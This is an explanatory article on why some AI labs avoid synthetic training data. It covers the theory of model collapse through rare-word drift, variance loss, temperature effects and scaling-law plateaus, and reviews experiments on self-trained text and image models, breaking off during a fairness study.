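# Why some AI labs avoid synthetic training data: model collapse and the evidence on human-only corpora

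## What synthetic data is and why training on it raises a worry

Synthetic data is training data produced by a generative model, such as text from a language model or pictures from an image generator. Developers make some of it on purpose and collect some by accident, because they train on text from the web and some of that text is machine-written. A few developers try to exclude all of it, at least from the first and largest stage of training, and a training set built that way is a human-only corpus. The best-known argument for excluding synthetic data is model collapse, the finding that generative models get worse when each one trains on the output of the one before.

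### The stages of training

A language model handles text as tokens, units the size of a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the probability of a whole text is the product of those steps:

$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. Training adjusts these numbers so that the model gives the training text a high probability. The model then writes by repeatedly drawing a token from its probabilities and adding it to the text. So a trained model is an estimate of the text it trained on, and anything it writes is a sample from that estimate, errors included.

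Developers train models in stages, each starting from the model that the previous stage produced. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes these stages in unusual detail. In pre-training, the model starts from scratch and learns to predict the next token in web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. This stage uses most of the computing power and gives the model most of its knowledge. The largest K2-Horizon model processed 15.1 trillion tokens during pre-training. Machine-written text can enter at this stage unlabelled among the web pages, or developers can generate documents and add them to the training data.

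Mid-training comes next, though the term has no settled definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pre-training and the final stages that mixes general text with more specialised data, such as code, mathematics and worked instructions. Mid-training is shorter than pre-training and longer than the stages that follow; for the largest K2-Horizon model, it used about 1.9 trillion tokens. *OctoThinker* (2025) lists "leveraging large-scale synthetic data" among the stage's ordinary purposes. The K2 Team also used mid-training to introduce agent trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an AI system carrying out a task with tools.

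Post-training comes next and has two main parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on demonstrations, typically a request paired with a good reply. People can write the replies, but another model can write them for far less money. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a verifier (a test, a program, a person or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The order varies. The largest K2-Horizon model, for example, went through reinforcement learning and then a last round of fine-tuning.

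Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, even when people supply the tasks and the scoring. A lab that builds a reasoning model this way therefore cannot avoid machine-written text altogether. If it describes its training data as human-generated, that description can only apply to the earlier stages of training.

### Five things that go by the same name

"Synthetic data" covers at least five different things, and a result about one of them often does not carry over to the others.

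- **Free samples.** A model writes, and whatever it writes becomes training data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, took a small language model called OPT-125m, showed it blocks of 64 tokens from a standard text collection, and had it predict the next 64 each time. The predictions, good or bad, made up the training set for the next model.
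- **Distillation.** One model trains to imitate the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think*, a piece of journalism from 2024, gives the example of Stanford researchers who fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 52,000 examples from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, for under $600.
- **Rephrasing.** A model rewrites a document that a person wrote, so that the content comes from the person and the wording from the model. One of the prompts that Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, tested begins "Rewrite the document as a comprehensive FAQ" and asks for the questions to run from foundational to advanced.
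- **Checked outputs.** A model produces many attempts, and only those that pass some check go into training. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model of that name, describes fine-tuning on roughly a million of the model's own written-out chains of reasoning, restricted to successful ones.
- **Accidental AI text.** Someone posts a chatbot's article on a website, a crawler collects the page, and the article enters a training set as ordinary web text. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) is about this sort of unintended contact, in which one company's model ends up training on text from another's.

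These categories overlap. A lab can take answers from a stronger model and then discard the wrong ones, which combines distillation with checking. Rephrasing can also involve invention. In another of their prompts, Niklaus and colleagues ask the model to turn a web document into a mathematical word problem with a worked solution, and the result may contain little from the original page. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model from the Russian company Yandex, uses different categories. It classifies augmented web pages as "semi-synthetic", along with generated or corrected solutions to existing problems, and reserves "fully synthetic" for tasks and solutions that a model generated from scratch. Two labs may therefore be counting different things when they report totals of "synthetic tokens".

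### Model collapse

Model collapse is the degradation of generative models over successive generations, when each generation trains on data that earlier models produced. Rare words, facts and styles (the "tail" of the distribution) disappear first, and if the process goes on long enough the output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original data. (Researchers do not all use the term in this sense, and some of the dispute over whether collapse is avoidable comes down to that.)

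A phrase may be so rare that even a large body of a model's output happens not to contain it. A new model trained only on that output cannot learn the phrase or pass it on to later models trained the same way. Common phrases are not at risk, so the material lost is always the unusual material.

Repetition is what separates this from ordinary distillation. A student model that trains once on a teacher's answers may pick up the teacher's faults, but Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, reserve the term for degradation that unfolds over many rounds. They write the training data at round $t$ as a mixture:

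$$\mathcal{D}_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{D}_0 + \lambda_t\, p_{\theta_t}$$

$\mathcal{D}_0$ is the distribution of human data, $p_{\theta_t}$ is the distribution that the current model produces, and $\lambda_t$ is the share of synthetic data in the training set. A human-only corpus has $\lambda_t = 0$, so no model output feeds back into training. At $\lambda_t = 1$, each model trains only on the previous model's output. Most real training sets that include synthetic data fall in between.

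The formula also models only one kind of synthetic data, free samples, which are raw draws from the latest model, $p_{\theta_t}$. Other kinds add information from outside the loop. A rephrased document keeps content that a person wrote, a checked solution reflects the result of a test, and distilled text contains information from a stronger model that the weaker one lacks. Accidental AI text comes from many models, and people edited some of it before posting it. Proofs and experiments about free samples therefore apply to these other kinds only indirectly. Experiments are needed to find how much outside information stops the decay, and the amount may differ between kinds.

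The name dates from May 2023, when Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023), in *The Curse of Recursion*, posted a preprint on what would happen once language models wrote much of the text online. The first version called the effect "model dementia". According to the team's post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, they dropped that after an objection from a colleague whose father had suffered from dementia. "Model collapse" echoes "mode collapse", an older term for a fault of generative adversarial networks, which can get stuck producing a limited set of outputs. (The preprint's title came from a chatbot. The team asked Google's Bard for ideas and picked one of its five.)

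The preprint's abstract says that "use of model-generated content in training" causes irreversible defects. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, published in Nature in July 2024, says "indiscriminate use" instead. This considerably weaker claim allows that careful use may be harmless or even helpful, and most of the later argument is about that possibility.

The worry was more about the web than about any lab's deliberate choices. If developers keep scraping the web, and models write more and more of it, future models will train on their predecessors' output even if no one intends it. The Light Blue Touchpaper post compares this to training a music model on Mozart, getting something like Salieri, and then training the next model on the Salieri. It adds that firms that had scraped the web early, or that control access to real human conversation at scale, would have an advantage, since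 text that people certainly wrote would become a scarce asset. When the Nature paper came out, many people concluded that training on synthetic data was a mistake altogether, Transformer reported that year.

### Developers on both sides

Most developers did not draw that conclusion. Niklaus and colleagues call synthetic data "a standard component" of training large language models, and they say its use has grown because the supply of usable web text no longer grows as fast as demand. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens that the data company DatologyAI generated for pre-training, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. The K2 Team's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens. *It's All Training* (2026) gives a recipe for training language models on synthetic data alone.

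In June 2026, by contrast, Microsoft's AI division introduced MAI-Thinking-1, a model it had pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens. It added no synthetic text to this data and tried to remove any AI-generated text collected by accident.

These developers' methods may all work, but the developers cannot all be right about which is best. The K2-Horizon results make it hard to argue that a large amount of synthetic text always ruins a model. In the team's comparison with four other open-weight models of the same period, its largest model came first or second on most tests of coding and of agentic work (tasks that a model carries out in many steps with tools). But the comparison cannot show whether the same model would have been better or worse with human text in place of the synthetic text, and it provides little evidence about what happens when the practice is repeated for five or ten generations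 of models.

Microsoft may have excluded synthetic text for reasons other than fear of collapse. A lab might want to know where its data came from, or to avoid inheriting the habits of another company's model. Microsoft AI's launch announcement, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, gives similar reasons. It says that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited" and that clean data matters for "quality, provenance, and control". It does not mention model collapse.

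A lab's own account of what went into its training data, and why, also needs checking. On launch day the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Microsoft as saying it had trained the model on "clean and commercially licensed data". The technical report describes a broader mixture of "publicly available and licensed" material. The publicly available part includes pages from a crawl of about 1.2 trillion, and publicly available pages are not necessarily licensed.

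## How errors build up when a model learns from its own output

Model collapse needs only a short loop: fit a model to data, draw samples from it, fit a new model to the samples, and repeat. With $S_0$ as the human data, $S_k$ as the training set of generation $k$ and $\theta_k$ as that generation's parameters,

$$\theta_k = \text{fit}(S_k), \qquad S_{k+1} = n \text{ samples from } p_{\theta_k}$$

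Every training set after $S_0$ consists entirely of the newest model's output. This is the replace regime, or $\lambda_t = 1$ in Xie and Hu's mixture formula. Shumailov and colleagues define a more general loop, in which each training set can also include the previous generation's data and some of the original data, but their proofs set both of those shares to zero. (The Nature article originally gave the wrong pair of shares as zero, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) corrected in *Author Correction*.) The loop also includes no text from other companies' models. The calculations below therefore describe an extreme case, and keeping the human data changes the outcome considerably.

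### Three sources of error

Models could be trained on earlier models' output indefinitely without harm if each model matched its training data perfectly and each sample matched its model perfectly. Shumailov and colleagues give three reasons why these matches are imperfect.

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" treats finite sampling as the main cause of these errors and calls it "statistical approximation error." A finite sample contains a little too much of some things, too little of others, and none of some rare ones. The next model learns these chance differences as if they were real patterns. The error shrinks as the sample grows and would vanish with infinite data.

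A model with **limited expressive power** may be unable to match the shape of the data, however much data it gets. Suppose the data form two separate humps and the model can only be a single bell curve. The best fit puts its peak between the humps, where there may be almost no data. On its own, this error enters only at the first fit, because the next bell curve can fit samples from a bell curve. Similarly, a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, loses all longer-range structure at the first fit. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves that, with unlimited data, the three-word patterns do not change after that.

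Even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training may not find the best fit. Shumailov and colleagues mention the built-in biases of stochastic gradient descent (the standard method for adjusting a network's parameters) and the choice of training objective as causes. This kind of error can recur at every generation. If training made a certain kind of phrase 5% rarer each time, twenty generations would reduce it to about 36% of its original frequency.

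The three kinds of error interact, and a more powerful model does not always reduce them. Extra flexibility can correct a poor fit, but it also lets the model fit the accidents of its sample more closely. An overfitted model may assign high probability to something that hardly appeared in the data. It then generates that thing often, and the next model learns from it as if it were genuine data, so repeated training can add nonsense as well as remove rare content.

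### How a rare word disappears

Take a word that makes up one in every thousand words, and draw a sample of 1,000 words independently. Each draw misses the word with probability 0.999, so the chance that the whole sample misses it is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If a word appears once per sample on average, more than a third of samples won't contain it. A model that only counts frequencies and is trained on one of those samples will give the word a probability of zero and can never produce it.

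A word of frequency $p$ is missing from $M$ samples with probability $(1-p)^M$. With 1,000 samples, the probability is about 90% for a word of frequency 1 in 10,000 and about 0.004% for one of frequency 1 in 100.

Riis shows that a word's expected frequency stays the same from each generation to the next, so the process isn't biased against rare words. In the example, the samples that contain the word contain it about 1.6 times on average, which offsets the samples that lack it. But a word's frequency also changes at random, and once it reaches zero it stays there. Geneticists call this Wright–Fisher drift, in which a small population loses rare gene variants by chance, without any selection against them. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) draws the same parallel, with the vocabulary in place of the gene variants.

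If the loop runs long enough, only one word is left. Shumailov and colleagues prove that this must happen to a model that only counts words, and that each word's chance of being the last one left equals its original frequency. The word in the example started at a frequency of 1 in 1,000, so it has a 999 in 1,000 chance of disappearing.

How long it takes depends on how often the word occurred at the start. For a word that appeared $\lambda$ times in the original data, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that

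$$\Pr(\text{word survives } k \text{ generations}) \ge 1 - e^{-\lambda/k}$$

The formula gives these minimum chances of survival:

| Occurrences in the original data | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 63% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

So a word needs roughly as many occurrences as there are generations to have a decent chance of lasting. Common words are fairly safe, but the rest of the vocabulary is less safe because a large share of the distinct words in ordinary text occur only a handful of times, though together they make up little of the text.

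The drift calculation is accurate for models that work by counting. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained trigram models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and on *Moby-Dick*, with 30,000 tokens per generation. After twelve generations of training only on the previous model's output, the training text had about a fifth as many rare words (those outside the 1,000 most frequent) as at the start. Le had predicted the loss from word frequencies alone, without fitting anything to the result, and the prediction was within 0.03 at every generation.

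A neural language model differs because it gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, however small, so an absent word can in principle come back. It can also build a rare word out of familiar pieces. When Le repeated the test with OPT-125m, the small pretrained model from the Nature experiments, the text still had 59% of its rare words after ten generations, where drift alone would have left 33%. Le attributes the difference to starting each generation from the same pretrained weights, which held knowledge that never passed through the loop. Riis does not claim that modern language models literally follow the counting dynamics.

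Counting models do suggest, though, that a phrase often loses its supporting context before any of its words disappear. Once a two-word lead-in has dropped out of the data, a trigram model falls back on predicting from one word, and then from none. Its output stays fluent but becomes more generic.

### How a bell curve narrows and wanders

The same loop does something similar to quantities on a continuous scale. Suppose the data follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ (the average squared distance from the mean, a measure of width). Draw $n$ samples and fit a new bell curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes the samples most probable:

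$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \hat\mu)^2$$

The fitted curve is slightly too narrow on average. Measured from the true mean, the samples have an average squared distance of $\sigma^2$. But the fit measures from the samples' own mean, which sits in the middle of them and so is closer to them than the true mean is. The difference is $(\hat\mu - \mu)^2$, which averages $\sigma^2/n$. Each generation therefore keeps, on average, a fraction $1 - 1/n$ of the variance, and after $k$ generations

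$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^k \sigma_0^2$$

With $n = 100$, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations. (A typical run does worse and keeps about 13%. A few runs in which the variance happened to grow pull the average up.)

The textbook correction for this bias, dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$, keeps the variance constant on average but does not prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues use the corrected estimate in their theorem and still find that the variance goes to zero with probability 1, because random errors multiply from one generation to the next. A 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original variance, so changes that cancel on average still shrink it over time. With $n = 100$, a typical run using the correction keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations. The bias does add to the loss, and *Improving Fairness and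 Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) reports that removing it from deep generative models slowed the decline.

The mean drifts at the same time. The average of $n$ samples misses the true mean by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, a tenth of the curve's width when $n = 100$. The next generation treats this slightly wrong mean as the centre and misses it in turn. Nothing pulls the curve back, because no later model sees the original data. Given the curve at generation $k$, the next mean is itself a draw from a bell curve:

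$$\mu_{k+1} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_k,\; \frac{\sigma_k^2}{n}\right)$$

The steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. With the maximum-likelihood fit, the sum over $k$ generations is

$$\text{Var}(\mu_k) = \sigma_0^2\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^k\right]$$

After 100 generations with $n = 100$, the variance of the mean across runs is 63% of the original variance, so the mean has typically moved by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. The other 37% is the variance left inside the curve, because the variety each model loses becomes differences between runs. Eventually every run narrows to a single point, and the points from many runs are spread as widely as the original data. The counting model ended the same way, with each run stuck on one word and the words across runs in their original proportions.

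Larger samples slow the collapse. With a million samples per generation, 100 generations would leave 99.99% of the average variance. Suresh and colleagues prove that the time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to $n$, and they conclude that collapse could be very slow in practice, assuming that training comes close to the ideal fit. That assumption leaves out errors from limited expressive power and imperfect training. A growing sample can also prevent collapse. In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proves that the refitted bell curve collapses unless the data grow fast enough or earlier data stay in the training set. If $n$ starts at 100 and doubles every generation, the losses shrink so quickly that about 98% of the average variance survives however long the loop runs.

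### Early and late collapse

Shumailov and colleagues call the initial loss of a distribution's tails early collapse and the eventual narrowing of the whole distribution late collapse. The survival table above covers both. After ten generations, most of the words that occurred once have disappeared but nearly all the common ones remain, which is early collapse. After enough generations, the common words disappear too, which is late collapse.

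Early collapse is easy to miss because, as Ott notes, average performance can look stable while rare patterns are already fading. If a model lost a set of words making up 1% of all text, it would still do as well on the other 99%, so its average score would barely move. According to Xie and Hu, clearer signs are that the most likely tokens become even more likely and that the output contains fewer distinct word sequences.

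The proofs guarantee late collapse only if the number of generations is unlimited. Over a few generations, complete collapse may or may not happen, as Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge, and its speed depends heavily on the problem. Early collapse is probably the more relevant danger for a developer choosing training data for the next model, because it can set in within a few generations and its losses are not evenly spread. Shumailov and colleagues point out that low-probability events often concern marginalised groups and matter for understanding complex systems.

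### How sampling settings speed up the loss

All the calculations so far assume that each model's samples are honest draws from its probabilities. Developers usually change those probabilities before sampling. The commonest adjustment is temperature, a number $T$ that reshapes a distribution $p$ into

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Sampling at temperature $T = 1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. Truncation removes the least likely tokens entirely. Top-$k$ sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens at each step, while top-$p$ (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), this threshold is usually between 0.9 and 0.95, and practitioners almost always combine temperature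 with one of these truncation methods.

Trimming a model's long tail of improbable tokens makes the individual text better, because much of what the model gets wrong is in that tail. Even small risks add up in a long text. If one token in a hundred were a bad draw from the tail, a passage of 300 tokens would have only about a 5% chance of avoiding them all.

Sampling at a temperature below 1 also makes the text a less accurate record of the model's learned probabilities. Suppose one word is six times as likely as another in some context. Sampling at $T = 0.9$ raises the ratio to about 7.3. A new model trained on the samples learns this higher ratio, and sampling from it at the same temperature raises the ratio again. After ten generations it is about 170 to 1. Sampling from a bell curve at temperature $T$ multiplies its variance by $T$, so at $T = 0.9$ only 35% of the variance is left after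 ten generations. Finite sampling with $n = 100$ takes about a hundred generations to reduce the variance that much. A larger sample doesn't prevent the loss from temperature, which occurs even with unlimited data.

*Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result about training loops that keep their old data and add the model's output to it. Sampling at any temperature other than 1 eventually ruins the model unless enough outside data is added at each step. Below 1, the output shrinks to a small set, and above 1, it flattens out until everything in a large set is equally likely. Keeping the original data doesn't prevent this in such a loop because that data becomes an ever smaller share of the total.

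The trade-off between quality and variety is clearest in image generators. Researchers at Rice University repeatedly trained image models on their own output, with a setting that mimicked people's habit of keeping only the best pictures. Rice Magazine's *AI's Mad Loops* reports that this bias preserved image quality for more generations but made diversity fall more steeply. In Rice University's *Breaking MAD*, a set of generated digits is still mostly legible after 20 rounds, but the images have clustered around a few high-quality examples.

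The results for text are less clear-cut. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, compared sampling methods over nine generations of two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. Their main measure was perplexity, the exponential of a model's average prediction error. Lower perplexity is better.

| Sampling method | GPT-2, start → generation 9 | SmolLM2, start → generation 9 |
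|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest token | 29 → 83 | 13 → 90 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 29 → 45 | 13 → 24 |
| Top-$k$ ($k = 50$) | 29 → 48 | 13 → 19 |
| Top-$p$ ($p = 0.95$) | 29 → 49 | 13 → 22 |
| Honest sampling ($T = 1$, no cut) | 29 → 59 | 13 → 15 |

For SmolLM2 the results fit the theory, and honest sampling did almost no harm. For GPT-2 honest sampling was worse than any of the milder adjustments. Its ninth-generation text was more varied than human writing and hardly resembled it, which suggests that the model's own mistakes had piled up with nothing to trim them. The adjustments had a cost too. At temperature 0.9 the diversity of the text fell by about 70% for both models, even though GPT-2's perplexity was at its lowest there. So trimming the tail can hold back one kind of error while it speeds up another, and which matters more probably depends on how good the model's tail was to begin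 with. (All these runs gave the models human-written openings to continue, so some human text entered at every generation.)

### Why more data can stop helping

Developers rely on scaling laws, which describe how a model's test loss (its average error on held-out data) falls as a power of the amount of training data. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) work out how losing the tail of the data distribution changes these laws.

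Their simplest model treats knowledge as a list of separate items, such as facts or skills, ranked from most to least common. Item $i$ comes up with probability

$$p_i \propto i^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta > 1$$

This is a power law, which word frequencies roughly follow. The learner has unlimited memory and only memorises, so it answers correctly on any item that appeared among its $T$ training samples and fails on every other item. Its error is the probability that a test item drawn from the original distribution was not among those samples.

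With $T$ samples, the learner has probably seen the items with $p_i$ above about $1/T$, which are the first $T^{1/\beta}$ or so on the list. For a power law, the items beyond rank $r$ have a total probability proportional to $r^{-(\beta-1)}$. Putting $T^{1/\beta}$ in place of $r$ gives the scaling law for clean data:

$$E_{\text{test}} \asymp T^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}$$

The symbol $\asymp$ means equal up to constant factors. Now let the training data come from a model that never produces anything beyond rank $k$. The learner can memorise the first $k$ items at most, and the rest of the list stays in the test. The law becomes

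$$E_{\text{test}} \asymp T^{-(\beta-1)/\beta} + k^{-(\beta-1)}$$

Collecting more samples shrinks only the $T$ term. Once $T$ passes roughly $k^\beta$, the $k$ term dominates and the error curve flattens. With $\beta = 3/2$ and a cut at $k = 1{,}000$, the curve starts to flatten at tens of thousands of samples. The items beyond the cut make up about 2.4% of the original distribution, so the error can never fall below about 2.4%. On clean data, every eightfold increase in samples would keep halving the error.

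Truncated sampling is one source of the cut, but a finite training set has the same effect. If the model that wrote the data had itself learned from $T_0$ samples, it never saw much beyond rank $T_0^{1/\beta}$. Writing $c = 1 - 1/\beta$, the law is then

$$E_{\text{test}} \asymp T^{-c} + T_0^{-c}$$

Under these assumptions, a student can't overcome the limits of its teacher's data, no matter how much text the teacher generates. Dohmatob and colleagues add up $n$ such cuts over $n$ generations and get $T^{-c} + nT_0^{-c}$, so the error floor rises linearly with $n$. That may be too pessimistic for plain resampling. An item needs about $n$ occurrences to last $n$ generations under Suresh and colleagues' survival formula, which would put the floor at about $(n/T_0)^c$. This grows more slowly than $n$ because $c$ is below 1.

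Low temperature thins the tail without cutting it off. It steepens the power law from $\beta$ to $\beta' = \beta/T_{\text{temp}}$, where $T_{\text{temp}}$ is the sampling temperature, and the error then falls as $T^{-(\beta-1)/\beta'}$. There is no plateau in this case, only a slower descent. With $\beta = 3/2$ and a temperature of 0.9, halving the error takes about ten times as much data instead of eight. (The paper's text at one point attributes the thinning to temperatures above 1, but its formula implies the opposite.)

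Large language models break most of the assumptions behind this law. They generalise, so a model that has learned how a kind of word or problem works can often handle a rare instance it never saw, whereas the memorising learner fails on every new item. They also have limited capacity, and the text they predict rarely has a single right continuation. Dohmatob and colleagues account for these last two differences in further versions of the learner, one with limited memory and one that predicts a distribution over next tokens from the current token. The plateau appears in both. However, both versions still learn each item or pair of tokens separately, so they don't show whether a learner that generalises would also plateau.

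The clean cut at rank $k$ is also unrealistic. Top-$p$ sampling removes tokens that are unlikely in a given context, but those tokens may be common in other contexts, so synthetic text more often loses an unusual use of a word than the word itself. Besides missing the tail of human text, synthetic text contains mistakes about common things, and the basic law has no term for those. When Dohmatob and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B on its own continuations of Wikipedia text, its scaling got worse from one generation to the next, as the theory predicts. But they sampled at temperature 0.9 with a top-$p$ cut of 0.9 throughout, so the result can't be attributed to any one of cutting, thinning or the model's own mistakes.

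## What experiments with repeated self-training found

Researchers have been testing repeated self-training on real models since 2023. Nearly every experiment has found some damage, but the results differ widely on how quickly it appears, what it affects first and how much human data is needed to delay or prevent it. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the teams generated and measured the text.

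### The founding studies

The best-known experiment is small. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning lowered its perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34. The team then trained each new model on the previous model's continuations of passages from WikiText-2, for nine generations, in five runs.

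With no original data carried over, perplexity on the human test articles rose by 20 to 28 points. When a random 10% of the original data was added at every generation, the damage was minor, and perplexity stayed roughly between 32 and 42. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because the second group of models also made ten passes over their training data instead of five.

Over successive generations, more of the text consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, as the theory of tail loss predicts. But a new tail also appeared, made up of sequences that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. To test whether such repetition was causing the collapse, the team penalised the models for repeating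 themselves, but perplexity doubled compared with the original runs.

These models generated their continuations with beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and ends with a single, very likely text. This discards far more of the tail than ordinary random sampling does. Always taking the likeliest token did the most harm in Drayson and colleagues' comparison, so the Nature experiment probably overstates how fast a model would decline if trained on random samples of its own text.

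Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at the role of human data in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. ("MAD" stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease.) They used StyleGAN2 to generate faces and a diffusion model to generate handwritten digits, training every generation from scratch. They used precision as a measure of how realistic the generated images were, and recall as a measure of how much of the variety in real images they covered.

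In the fully synthetic loop, where each model was trained only on earlier models' images, quality and variety both fell within five generations, and by the tenth the digits were illegible. The faces developed a cross-hatched pattern, a fault of the generator that grew stronger with each generation. In a second loop, the team added the same set of real images to every training set, which slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In a third, they added new real images at every generation, and with enough of them neither quality nor variety declined.

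Later papers report milder outcomes for the second loop. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) describes cases in which performance levels off at or below that of the first generation instead of steadily worsening. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) cites a finding that repeated fine-tuning need not cause collapse if the share of synthetic data is low enough.

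*The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (Guo, Shang and colleagues, 2023) reported the first detailed measurements of how repeated self-training affects variety in text. The team fine-tuned OPT-350M, a larger model from the same family as the one in the Nature paper, for six generations on each of three tasks: summarising news articles, completing scientific abstracts, and writing stories from short prompts. The first generation trained on human text, and each later one trained only on the previous generation's output. Every generation started from the same pretrained weights. The team scored lexical diversity (here, the percentage of three-word sequences that are unique), syntactic diversity (how much sentence structures differ) and semantic diversity (how much meanings differ). The table gives the scores for human text and for the output of generations 1 and 6.

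| Task | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81.1 → 68.5 → 49.2 | 3.17 → 1.65 → 0.82 | 46.6 → 47.2 → 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | 75.0 → 48.3 → 29.5 | 4.52 → 3.80 → 4.10 | 40.4 → 39.4 → 37.1 |
| Stories | 70.6 → 44.2 → 38.6 | 4.84 → 4.23 → 1.96 | 43.7 → 41.4 → 42.5 |

Variety in wording and sentence structure fell much more than variety in meaning. For stories and abstracts, though, most of the loss in wording happened at generation 1, before any synthetic text entered training, rather than over the five synthetic generations. A small model trained on human stories writes much less varied stories than people do.

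Guo, Shang and colleagues conclude that diversity declines fastest in the most creative task, story writing. That holds for sentence structure, but after generation 1 the stories lost the smallest share of their lexical diversity and the abstracts lost the most. Different sampling settings may explain part of the difference between tasks. The summaries used a temperature of 0.3 and a top-$p$ of 0.1, which leaves very little of the tail of the distribution, while the stories used 0.7 and 0.9.

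The team tried two changes on the story task. Discarding the 20% of stories that a classifier rated least grammatical made diversity fall considerably faster, probably because such filters give conventional writing higher scores. Replacing a fifth of each training set with human stories that no earlier model had been trained on barely slowed the decline. Fresh data did prevent degradation in the image experiments, but Alemohammad and colleagues' claim was about having enough of it, and a fifth may be too little.

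Perplexity rose in the Nature experiment, where Shumailov and colleagues measured it on human articles. It fell from 12.5 to 2.5 in the news-summary experiment, where Guo, Shang and colleagues used it to check how well each model fitted its training data. That data was becoming more and more predictable, so a fall in perplexity on it can be a symptom of collapse.

### Facts and social bias

In 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly studied what goes wrong before the text becomes visibly bad. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, tested whether a model loses facts before it loses fluency. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a one-billion-parameter model from Google, on Wikipedia text in which synthetic continuations made up 25%, 50% or 100% of the training set, and followed it for about 14 generations. (An appendix defines these percentages as the human share, but the results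 only make sense with the main text's definition.) At each generation, the model answered 500 questions from five subjects in MMLU, a widely used exam-style test of knowledge.

Accuracy fell while the model kept answering in the right format and assigning high probabilities to its answers. With fully synthetic data, the decline began within the first few generations, and the output later became incoherent, with accuracy close to chance. With 50% synthetic data, the decline began around the middle of the run, and with 25% it began only late.

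One question in the paper is what two groups in ancient India both opposed. In the 50% run, the model gave the correct answer, Brahminic orthodoxy, with 95% probability at generation 1, but by generation 11 it was choosing "legalistic asceticism" with 98% probability. The original model had also answered wrongly, so fine-tuning corrected the answer before making it wrong again.

Some of the apparent loss of knowledge may be a loss of the ability to handle a prompt. On US history questions in the 50% condition, prompts with worked examples stopped working by generation 6, while prompts asking the same models for a short answer stayed above chance until about generation 8.

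Keisha and colleagues also restricted the corpus to text about world religions. Accuracy on that subject then fell by 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 points with general Wikipedia text. Over 14 generations, that is a loss of less than one point compared with about 12. The measurement covers only world religions, so the effect on other subjects is unknown.

The experiment had no control run using only human-written text. Repeatedly fine-tuning a small model on a small corpus might damage its general knowledge even if people wrote all the text. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) included such a control, and it mattered a lot.

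In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 short professional biographies totaling about 2 million tokens. The model then generated replacement biographies in one of two ways. In the seeded version, it continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography, so on average about half of each text was synthetic. In the few-shot version, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three human examples. The researchers then trained the model on the new biographies and repeated the cycle. They trained a control model on the original human biographies every time.

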